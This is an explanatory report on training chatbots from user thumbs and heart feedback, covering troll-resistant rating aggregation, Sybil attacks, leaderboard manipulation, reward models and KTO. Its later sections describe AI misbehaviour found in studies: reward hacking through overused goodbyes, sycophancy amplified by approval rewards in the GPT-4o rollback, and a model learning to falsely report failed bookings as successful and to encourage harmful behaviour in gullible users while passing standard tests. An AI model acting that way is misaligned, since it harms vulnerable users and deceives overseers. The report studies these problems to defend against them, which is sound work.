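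Trolls will rarely make up 90% of a product's users, but they can corrupt the feedback on a particular subject just by outnumbering the helpers who rate it. They do more harm when they all tell the same lie, because the checking model can learn a consistent false pattern, whereas random labels mostly add noise.

### Collecting several ratings of each response

In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposes a solution borrowed from automated essay scoring, where several people grade overlapping sets of essays and a statistical model corrects for strict and lenient graders. The developer sends each message to several users, then applies latent class analysis, which infers the true labels from the pattern of ratings without using the text of the messages.

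The model assumes that every response belongs to one of two groups, A and B. Each user has one probability of flagging a response in A and another for B. Within a group, the model treats different users' ratings as independent. In this small example, five users have rated the same ten responses:

| Response | Truth | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Like | Like | Flag | Flag | Like |
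| 2–7 | Good | Like | Like | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 8 | Good | Like | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 9–10 | Bad | Flag | Flag | Like | Like | Like |

Users 1 and 2 are helpers and the other three are trolls, though the developer doesn't know this. A majority vote would get nine of the ten responses wrong. Latent class analysis uses expectation–maximization, which here works as follows:

1. Guess the groups. One possible start is to put the responses that most users flagged (2–8) in A and the rest (1, 9 and 10) in B. A then has 70% of the responses.
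2. Estimate how often each user flags responses in each group. With so few ratings, it helps to add one imaginary flag and one imaginary like per user to each group, so that no rate is exactly 0% or 100%. User 1 flagged none of the seven responses in A, which gives a rate of 1/9, or 11%. For users 1 to 5, the rates are 11%, 22%, 89%, 89% and 89% in A, and 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20% in B.
3. Use these rates to recalculate which group each response belongs to. For response 1, multiply each group's share of the responses by the probability of the five ratings it received:

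   A: 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.78 × 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.042

   B: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.006

The chance that response 1 belongs to A is therefore about 87%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change, counting each response toward both groups in proportion to its chance of belonging to each.

After one round, only response 1 has moved, to A. A now contains the eight good responses and B contains the two bad ones.

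The ratings alone don't show which group is good. If every user were the opposite type and every response had the opposite quality, the table would be the same. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is good, since any decent chatbot should give good responses more than half the time. In the example, this assumption makes all ten labels correct.

If the assumption is wrong, the method swaps the two groups and gets nearly everything wrong. The assumption could fail by chance in a small batch. If 30% of a chatbot's responses are bad, about 5% of batches of ten will contain more bad responses than good ones. It could also fail if the developer collected extra ratings only for flagged responses, because about half of the flagged messages in the BlenderBot 3 audit were good. Having trusted reviewers judge a few responses would be a safer way to tell which group is which.

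### Why consistent trolls are easier to handle

Ilagan tested the method on 200 messages from a Meta safety dataset, with 50 simulated users. Each message went to five users chosen at random, so the average user labelled 20. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of users, and 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe. "Diligent" trolls reversed 80% or 95% of their labels, while "lazy" ones replaced the same share with random labels. Ilagan ran each of the 16 combinations 500 times and compared the results with a majority vote.

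When 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always did better than the majority vote. With this mix of users, a majority vote among five of them would be correct on only about 2% of messages. Latent class analysis can do better because a troll who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as a helper who is right 95% of the time, once the method distinguishes them. If every user's error rate were known exactly, five such ratings would give the right answer 99.9% of the time. In practice, the method has to estimate these rates from about 20 labels per user.

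When 90% of users were lazy trolls who labelled at random 95% of the time, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote. Random labels contain no information. With only five helpers among 50 users, about 58% of messages would reach no helper, so even a developer who knew who the helpers were would have little evidence for how to label those messages.

Ilagan also trained classifiers on the recovered labels and found a similar pattern, though with only five runs per combination. The method takes little compute. The 8,000 runs without classifier training took about 2.2 hours on ordinary processors, or about one second each. Ilagan didn't run the cross-validation filters for comparison, so the argument that they would have done worse against a troll majority is plausible but untested.

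The method requires at least twice as many messages as users. Each user must also have given both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, so the developer has to drop anyone who has given only one kind.

A more serious problem is that the simulated trolls lied about randomly chosen messages. Real trolls might rate honestly except when an answer mentions a certain politician. Their honest ratings would lead the method to treat them as reliable, even when they rate answers that mention that politician.

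### Ratings of private conversations

Latent class analysis needs several people to rate the same response, but chatbot users normally rate private responses that nobody else sees. Ilagan acknowledges that having users check each other's conversations raises privacy concerns. This checking also takes more work, since each user in the experiment gave 20 labels, five times as many as would have been needed to rate each of the 200 messages once.

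A developer could avoid the privacy problem by asking users to rate responses to staff-written prompts, or responses from conversations that other users had agreed to share. The developer could use these ratings to estimate how reliable each user is and weight the user's private clicks accordingly. But a troll who recognised the shared items could rate them honestly and lie everywhere else, so the method seems better suited to a panel of volunteers who review a batch of responses than to everyday clicks.

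### What related methods guarantee

Latent class analysis for raters goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper on estimating observers' error rates. Their model gives each rater a table of probabilities, like the matrices in SafetyMix, and estimates these tables and the true labels together. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) states that methods of this kind work well in most situations but have no theoretical guarantees. Expectation–maximization can converge to a poor solution if its starting guess is bad.

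Jagabathula and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold even if some raters follow their own strategy. Their simpler method uses only items on which raters disagree. For each item, a rater receives a penalty of 1 divided by the number of raters who gave the same label. If four raters like a response and one flags it, the four get 1/4 each and the fifth gets 1. The developer removes the raters with the highest average penalties.

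The guarantees for this method apply when every item has many raters and everybody rates the same number of items. If all raters make only random errors, the more reliable ones get lower penalties. If some adversaries always give the same label, and half of the items truly deserve it, a perfectly accurate rater gets a lower penalty than they do only when the share of honest raters exceeds

1 / (1 + μ)

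Here μ is twice the honest raters' average accuracy, minus 1. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, they must make up more than 62.5% of all raters, so the method doesn't solve a troll majority. In the ten-response example, the two helpers would have average penalties of 0.53 and 0.46, while each troll's would be about a third, so the developer would remove the helpers.

A second method limits the damage that a small group can do when its members work together and can see everyone else's labels. For each disputed item, it penalises one rater from each side, spreading the penalties as evenly as it can. Raters involved in many disputes still receive the most penalties. The guarantee assumes that honest raters are always right. If the items are divided as evenly as possible among the honest people who rated them, k adversaries can corrupt at most the total number of items held by the 2k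 honest raters with the largest shares. For example, if each honest rater's share is five items, ten adversaries can corrupt at most 100.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that some damage is unavoidable. If only ten honest people have rated a set of 100 responses, ten trolls can give the opposite ratings. No method that uses only the ratings can then guarantee getting more than half of the 100 right.

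On five real crowdsourcing datasets, the second method improved majority voting by an average of 2.5% and expectation–maximization by 3%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the number of removals, up to ten, that worked best. In simulations with adversaries who always lied and rated many items, removing people made expectation–maximization less accurate because it had learned to reverse their labels. This fits Ilagan's finding that consistent liars are useful.

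*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that some fraction α of the data is honest, with each honest example drawn independently from the distribution of interest, and assumes nothing about the rest. When α is half or less, the bad data can look like a reasonable dataset with a different answer. The method therefore returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right, and uses a small set of trusted examples to pick one. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 candidates to 100 roughly doubles it.

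The method becomes less accurate as the honest share of users, α, shrinks. When it estimates an average, its error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so the error doubles when the honest share falls from 40% to 10%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods could produce only low-accuracy lists, which also limited the accuracy of the final choice. The guarantees cover convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those nearby. Training a chatbot isn't a convex problem, so the theory supports using a trusted set but doesn't predict how well it would work.

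Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use the trusted set to decide how much weight each source of data should get. For each source i, they find the model whose error rate differs most between that source and the trusted set, and call this difference the discrepancy, d_i. They then choose weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimize

Σ w_i·d_i + λ·√(Σ w_i² / m_i)

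where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours spreading the weight across many examples, and λ sets the balance between them. The guarantee is a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. It holds however many sources are corrupt, but it assumes that the trusted examples come from the situation in which people will use the model.

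In one set of experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert divided animal photographs into 60 groups of 500 and trusted one group. They corrupted some or all of the others, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 55 of the 59 untrusted groups corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on the trusted group alone in 325 of 510 tests, and significantly worse in none. With all 59 corrupted, there was no significant difference in any test.

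Ten clicks from one chatbot user provide far less evidence than a group of 500 photographs, so a developer could treat a larger group, such as all accounts created in the same week, as one source. But the discrepancy is based on average error, so a source with 2% dishonest ratings can change it by at most two percentage points. If those ratings all concern one politician, the trusted set needs enough answers about that politician to reveal them.

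### One person with many accounts

A single troll can become a crowd by opening many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give a formula for what such an attack costs when it needs N actions and each account can perform at most m:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · (cost per account) + N · (cost per action) + set-up cost

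The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose 100 matching examples are enough for an attack, as they were in one of Hillel and colleagues' tests. If each account can contribute at most two examples to the training set, the attacker needs 50 accounts. With a cap of ten examples per account, the attacker needs ten accounts, and without a cap, one account is enough.

The cap only helps if accounts are hard to get. A troll can easily get 50 email addresses, but 50 verified phone numbers take more effort. Honest users usually have a phone number already, but some may behave differently, or leave, if they have to give up their anonymity. The cap should also limit how many examples each account contributes to the whole training set, because with a limit of only two examples a week, one patient troll could contribute 100 in less than a year.

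If the developer keeps only two ratings from each account and discards the rest, individual trolls become harder to spot, because two ratings are too few to judge a user by. It is better to store all of an account's ratings to judge its reliability, but train on only two. An attacker who submits just two ratings from each account will still look innocent, so the developer also has to compare accounts with each other.

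The developer can train only on feedback from accounts at least a month old, so that an attacker can't open 50 accounts and use them the same day. This rule delays an attacker who plans ahead, but doesn't stop one who buys old accounts. It also excludes honest newcomers, who may notice problems that regular users have learned to work around. The developer can still read newcomers' complaints without training on them.

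Near-duplicate prompts are another sign of coordination. Huang and colleagues suggest rejecting prompts that somebody has already used, or giving them less weight. An attacker can easily get a language model to reword a prompt 50 times, so the check should look for similar meanings as well as similar wording. Many honest people also ask the same questions, especially about the news, so the developer could limit the total weight of each cluster of similar prompts instead of deleting the ratings.

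A sudden burst of flags can expose an attacker who acts quickly. If answers about a certain politician usually get ten flags a day, 110 in one day will stand out. But if the attacker spreads the extra 100 over 100 days, the total rises from about 1,000 to 1,100, which could easily be an ordinary change in interest. Honest users can also cause a burst, for instance if an update has made the chatbot worse on that subject. A burst is therefore a good reason to hold the flags back and have trusted reviewers check some of the responses, but not to discard the flags automatically.

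### Defences in public chatbot rankings

Public chatbot rankings have faced similar problems. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* named Sybil attacks as a particular concern. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. When the paper came out in January 2025, they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

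Huang and colleagues also simulated a statistical check on voters. It calculates how likely a typical honest user would be to cast the same votes as a given user, and flags that user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have votes that unlikely. This caught attackers who voted randomly when their favourite model wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking then. Slightly altering the published ranking made the copying detectable, but made the ranking less accurate for everybody.

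A chatbot developer has an advantage here because it doesn't need to publish what typical thumbs feedback looks like. However, a 1% threshold would wrongly flag about 10,000 out of a million honest users, so the check is more useful for choosing whom to review than whom to ban.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, recommend verified logins, checks for voters whose choices always help the same model, and limits on viewing many comparisons without voting. Those limits wouldn't suit an ordinary chatbot, because its users ignore the feedback buttons most of the time. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that nobody can skew the ranking by submitting many questions of one kind. For thumbs feedback, equal weights could backfire, because a troll who invented an obscure subject would have as much influence as everyone who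 asked about a common one. Weighting subjects by how many people ask about them seems safer.

Fleisig and colleagues tested one defence against people who submit extra models to change the ranking. Giving more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places. They didn't test the checks on voters, and they expect manipulation to remain hard to detect when it is spread across a group or affects only some of a user's votes.

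They also found that the number of manipulated votes needed to shift the ranking grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset. Honest votes can dilute false ones because both are about the same models. A larger dataset therefore protects a ranking better than it protects a chatbot, where most honest ratings are about subjects other than the one the attacker is targeting.

Even without an attack, a ranking can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) looked for the smallest change that would alter a result. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, leaving out five was enough to change the top model. Under a stricter rule, two models counted as having swapped places only if their confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible scores, no longer overlapped. Swaps then required 13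 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets altering up to 5% of the votes could still produce one. A developer could run a similar test on flags by checking whether an apparent problem with answers about tax disappears when a handful of accounts are left out.

None of these defences would stop an attacker with enough money. Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to block an attacker who hires many real people, since each of them would have a genuine account and a normal voting history.

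## Building a reward model and limiting its influence

Some false ratings will get past every check on users and accounts, but the developer can still limit how much they change the chatbot. One way is to train the chatbot on a reward model's predictions instead of directly on users' ratings.

### Why predictions can be better than clicks

A reward model can score the roughly 96% of BlenderBot 3's messages that nobody rated. It can also correct some of the users' clicks, because training moves its prediction for each kind of response toward the average click for that kind. The audit estimated that 37% of the clicks on good messages were thumbs-down, compared with 84% of the clicks on bad messages. A reward model that could perfectly distinguish good messages from bad ones by their text would learn to predict those percentages. If the developer then labeled a message bad whenever the predicted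 chance of a thumbs-down was above 50%, every label would be right, even though 30% of the clicks were wrong.

This works only if the wrong clicks are spread evenly. If users flag most of the correct answers on one subject, the reward model will also give low scores to correct answers on that subject that nobody flagged.

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters. They scored its replies from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with replies that members of their lab considered good. Training directly on users' clicks lowered the score from 16.5 to 15.2. When they instead used the clicks to train a reward model, which then labeled the bot's logged messages, the score was 16.8. It was 17.5 when the reward model also learned from crowdworkers and older safety datasets. These differences are small, and the measure is crude because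 a good reply can use quite different words. It is also unclear whether the reward model helped by correcting clicks or just by supplying many more labels.

Thumbs data rarely includes two answers to the same question, so a reward model trained on it could be bad at choosing between answers. Han and colleagues tested this with a public dataset of paired preferences. They kept one response from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad according to whether the annotator had preferred it, and trained a reward model on these single labels. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than a model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. Real thumbs are probably harder to learn from, because users choose which responses to rate.

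### How much to spend on annotation

Xu and colleagues had about 94,000 clicks from users and 23,000 messages labelled by crowdworkers. They used 84% of each set for training and tested the reward models on messages on which three crowdworkers all agreed.

| Training data | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' clicks | 80.7% |
| Users' clicks, without suspect users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
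| Crowdworker labels and filtered clicks | 89.2% |

Filtering out suspect users closed only about a sixth of the gap between clicks and crowdworker labels. A second experiment shows how few crowdworker labels it takes to do better than the clicks:

| Messages labelled by crowdworkers | Accuracy without clicks | Accuracy with about 80,000 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
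| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Adding all the clicks to 3,862 labelled messages helped about as much as labelling another 1,500 messages would have, but adding them to 7,724 labelled messages made no real difference.

With three people judging each message at 20 cents per judgment, labelling 1,931 messages would cost about $1,200 and labelling 7,724 about $4,600. Going from there to 19,312 would cost another $7,000 and add less than two percentage points. At these prices, it makes sense to buy several thousand labels before building an elaborate troll filter. After that, spending on subjects where the reward model does badly would probably help more than buying more labels of the same kind.

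The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because crowdworkers also provided the test labels. If the crowdworkers missed factual errors that users had flagged, a model trained on their labels would learn to miss such errors too, and the test would count this as correct. Annotation also doesn't replace deployment, because the crowdworkers needed realistic conversations from users to label.

Clicks were particularly poor training data for safety. Adding the filtered clicks to the crowdworker labels lowered the model's accuracy on a separate safety test from 90.4% to 87.6%. Adding the older safety datasets as well raised it to 98.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary messages to 87.5%. For their largest chatbot, Xu and colleagues used both the reward model and a separate safety classifier. They ignored labels with a predicted probability of 80% or less and added simple rules to catch faults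 the reward model had missed, such as repeated phrases.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Honest users can also teach a reward model the wrong thing. Han and colleagues trained one on the hearts that people gave Meta AI's responses. Only 0.1% of messages got a heart, so a model could have been 99.9% accurate by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore increased the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%.

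This makes hearts look about 100 times as common as they are, so a raw prediction of 10% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%. The inflation doesn't change which of two responses the model ranks higher, which is what matters for training a chatbot. On later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. But it was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style.

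They then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward. The weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, so in the third version hearts counted as much as safety. Paid annotators had supplied the judgements behind the helpfulness and safety rewards.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
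|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. By the pair formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, if the gap were the same for every prompt. This is a noticeable but moderate loss. Safety got slightly worse in both versions that learned from hearts, despite the separate safety reward.

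The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to give them higher scores, and the chatbot with the highest heart weight began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot replied with a goodbye each time. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

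The goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million messages, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280, while messages containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000. If each extra "bye" message was twice as likely as average to get a heart, these messages would have added only about 20 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest may have come from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing every unnecessary goodbye could therefore still leave a chatbot that had learned to please people rather than inform them.

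Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also gets a high helpfulness score. Suppose a useful answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for hearts, while an unnecessary goodbye scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 2 for hearts. If the developer weights helpfulness at 0.7 and hearts at 0.3, the goodbye scores higher overall, 1.23 to 1.05. If a response needs at least 1.2 for helpfulness before its hearts count, the useful answer scores higher. Han and colleagues didn't test this rule, and its success would depend on how well the helpfulness model recognises bad answers.

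### A safety reward instead of a filter

Han and colleagues tried to remove unsafe adversarial examples from the heart data with a small classifier, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias instead.

The filter may have failed because much of the bias came from honest users, who seldom reward refusals. Even after the developer removes every harmful response that got a heart, refusals still look unpopular. Filtering by user can't fix this either. The safety reward addresses the problem more directly because it trains the chatbot to refuse harmful requests whatever users think of refusals.

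But the safety reward protects against only some of what trolls can do. It won't penalise a polite answer with a false date, or detect that trolls have flagged every good answer about a politician. A safety model trained to recognise harmful requests could also easily miss the false news and insecure code that simulated attackers promoted in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Han and colleagues left another gap by using a separate set of prompts for each reward. The safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harm, while the heart reward scored answers to ordinary users' prompts. The chatbot could apply what it had learned from one set to the other, but nothing directly penalized an answer to an ordinary prompt for being unsafe.

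Keeping the adversarial examples was more reasonable for hearts than it would be for flags. A troll who withholds a heart has almost no effect, because 99.9% of messages don't get one anyway. With a thumbs-down button, a troll can mark a good answer as bad. A few hundred false flags about one politician would hardly affect average accuracy, so the small average gain from Xu and colleagues' user filter isn't a good reason to leave it out. A developer who trains on flags should use both a user filter and a separate safety reward, since they catch different problems.

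### Using thumbs predictions only to rank responses

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, including the thumbs-up. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictions mostly agreed with a reward model based on annotators' preferences. The researchers still did not use the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit their biases.

Earlier, users had rewarded a final answer but not the sensible question that led to it. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A chatbot trained to maximize predicted thumbs-up would therefore learn to flatter people and say goodbye, much as Meta AI did.

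Other biases make the predictions less informative. The models based their predictions partly on the subject of the conversation, and relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Neither helps identify the best of several candidate answers to the same prompt, so a model can predict clicks accurately while having learned little about what makes one answer better than another.

Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the main reward, because they could control the quality of that data. After their twelfth version did poorly with users, they used the predictions of user behaviour only as additional scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling.

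Ranking limits how much a bias in the reward model can change the chatbot in one round. If 0.72% of the chatbot's responses contain "bye" and the developer picks one of four candidates for each prompt, at most about 2.9% of the chosen responses can contain it, even if the reward model always prefers a goodbye. Reinforcement learning and many rounds of ranking have no such limit, because each step starts from the chatbot that the previous step produced. Han and colleagues picked the best of four candidates at each of about 10,000 training steps, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

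A developer can look for such biases before training. Nie and colleagues compare how often features like emojis, long answers and particular phrases appear in preferred and rejected responses. A similar check on the heart data would have shown that "bye" doubled the chance of a heart.

A chatbot can pick up a habit that its reward model doesn't favour. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before their reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Chatbots tend to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and the training prompts contained emojis. The developer may therefore have to remove emojis from the prompts as well as from the text that the reward model scores.

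### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Thumbs ratings aren't its only source, so replacing users with paid annotators doesn't remove it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on preference data from Anthropic, in which agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

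Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 55% of answers that agree with them and 50% of equally good answers that don't. A reward model that predicts this perfectly will score the agreeing answers 0.2 higher, because σ(0.2) is 55% and σ(0) is 50%. If training reaches the best possible balance between this reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, then

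odds of agreeing after training = odds before · e^(0.2/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree about 23% of the time when β is 1, but 65% of the time when β is 0.1. A gap of five percentage points in the clicks can thus become a change of 45 points in the chatbot's behaviour. More clicks wouldn't help, because the reward model has already measured the users' preference correctly.

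A higher β reduces this effect but also slows every improvement the developer wants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more specific correction that prevents training from making the chatbot agree more often with users' opinions, and otherwise keeps the result as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. This correction would not remove any sycophancy the chatbot had before training, and the developer would need a reliable way to measure agreement.

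### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with several rewards, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

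OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT uses memory of earlier conversations and how recent its training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It thinks the thumbs reward probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Changes to the reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, while a thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points higher. The frank answer wins only if the thumbs reward makes up less than a third of the total weight. Two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight to user approval would pass separate tests, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

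Before release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the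 time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Neither post mentions trolls. The users who clicked thumbs-up may well have liked the answers, so a perfect troll filter might have changed nothing. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps the other changes, so it's uncertain how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy. The company called its account an early assessment and said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

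Long-term satisfaction may be hard to use as a reward. Han and colleagues found that individual responses predict hearts much better than they predict outcomes such as whether a user returns. People can also stay satisfied with a chatbot that misleads them, as some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study apparently did.

Later models have been less sycophantic by their developers' own measurements. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a targeted OpenAI test in which the rate of sycophancy fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to below 6% for GPT-5. Even when the average is low, the rate can be high in particular subjects. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those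 about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship support was also one of the areas where Han and colleagues' training had raised hearts the most, so developers should be especially careful about rewarding approval there.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot may also learn to treat people differently according to what they will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for its latest responses, using KTO, which needs no reward model.

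Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. In one set of conversations, users talked about problems such as drug use or violent urges. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error message the user couldn't see. Other users asked whether they should try something harmful, or wanted an opinion on a political question. At first, every simulated user could be won over by a harmful answer.

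Llama had already been trained for safety and rarely behaved badly at the start, except when users asked whether to try something harmful. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users tended to give a thumbs-down when it admitted an error. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too.

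The researchers then made only some of the users in the drug and violence conversations easy to manipulate. Their background information suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% were easy to manipulate, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do this without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

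The other 98% of ratings don't protect the vulnerable users, because they teach the model how to answer independent people, and the model can tell the two groups apart. For much the same reason, honest ratings don't always dilute an attack. The problem would hardly show in the overall approval rate. If harmful answers raised approval among the 2% from 50% to 90%, the average across all users would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement.

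A reward model might not prevent this either. Its input also includes the conversation, so it could learn that certain people approve of harmful answers. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early experiments with a variant of expert iteration, which trains a model on its own highest-rated responses. That method resembles rejection sampling, so using thumbs only to rank candidates may not be enough when users give harmful answers high ratings.

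They tried adding ordinary safety examples, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, check each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting this subtler behaviour.

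Standard tests missed much of the change in the model's behavior. When 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training could make a model look better on such tests while it still encouraged drug use and violence. The tests contained few of the cues that made the model behave badly. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of conversations used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

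The experiments used simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward harmful answers in certain situations. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit such users, but not how often this would happen with a real chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-ups were unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly react in these ways.

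Paid annotators make this kind of targeting harder, because the conversations they judge normally contain nothing about them. Users who rate their own conversations, however, have revealed a lot about themselves to the chatbot. A developer could remove stored memories and profile details from the training data, but the messages may still show that someone is lonely or easily persuaded. It would therefore be safer to have trusted reviewers judge a sample of personal conversations, and to leave users' approval out of the reward wherever the reviewers often disagree with it.

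Researchers can also study manipulation with real people without training a chatbot on their approval. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. A developer comparing a chatbot before and after training on thumbs feedback would need both measures, because the model could use these tactics more often without changing anyone's beliefs or decisions, or use them rarely but still sway a few people.

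## Training directly on thumbs with KTO

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for this kind of data. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people judge gains and losses inspired the formula.

### How KTO learns from one label

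For each rated response y to a conversation x, KTO compares how likely the model in training and the frozen reference model are to write it:

r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the response's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. If training has doubled the response's probability, r is log 2, or about 0.69, and if training has halved it, r is −0.69. Ethayarajh and colleagues call r a reward, but it comes from the chatbot's own probabilities, not from a separate model. When training begins, the two models are identical, so r is zero for every response.

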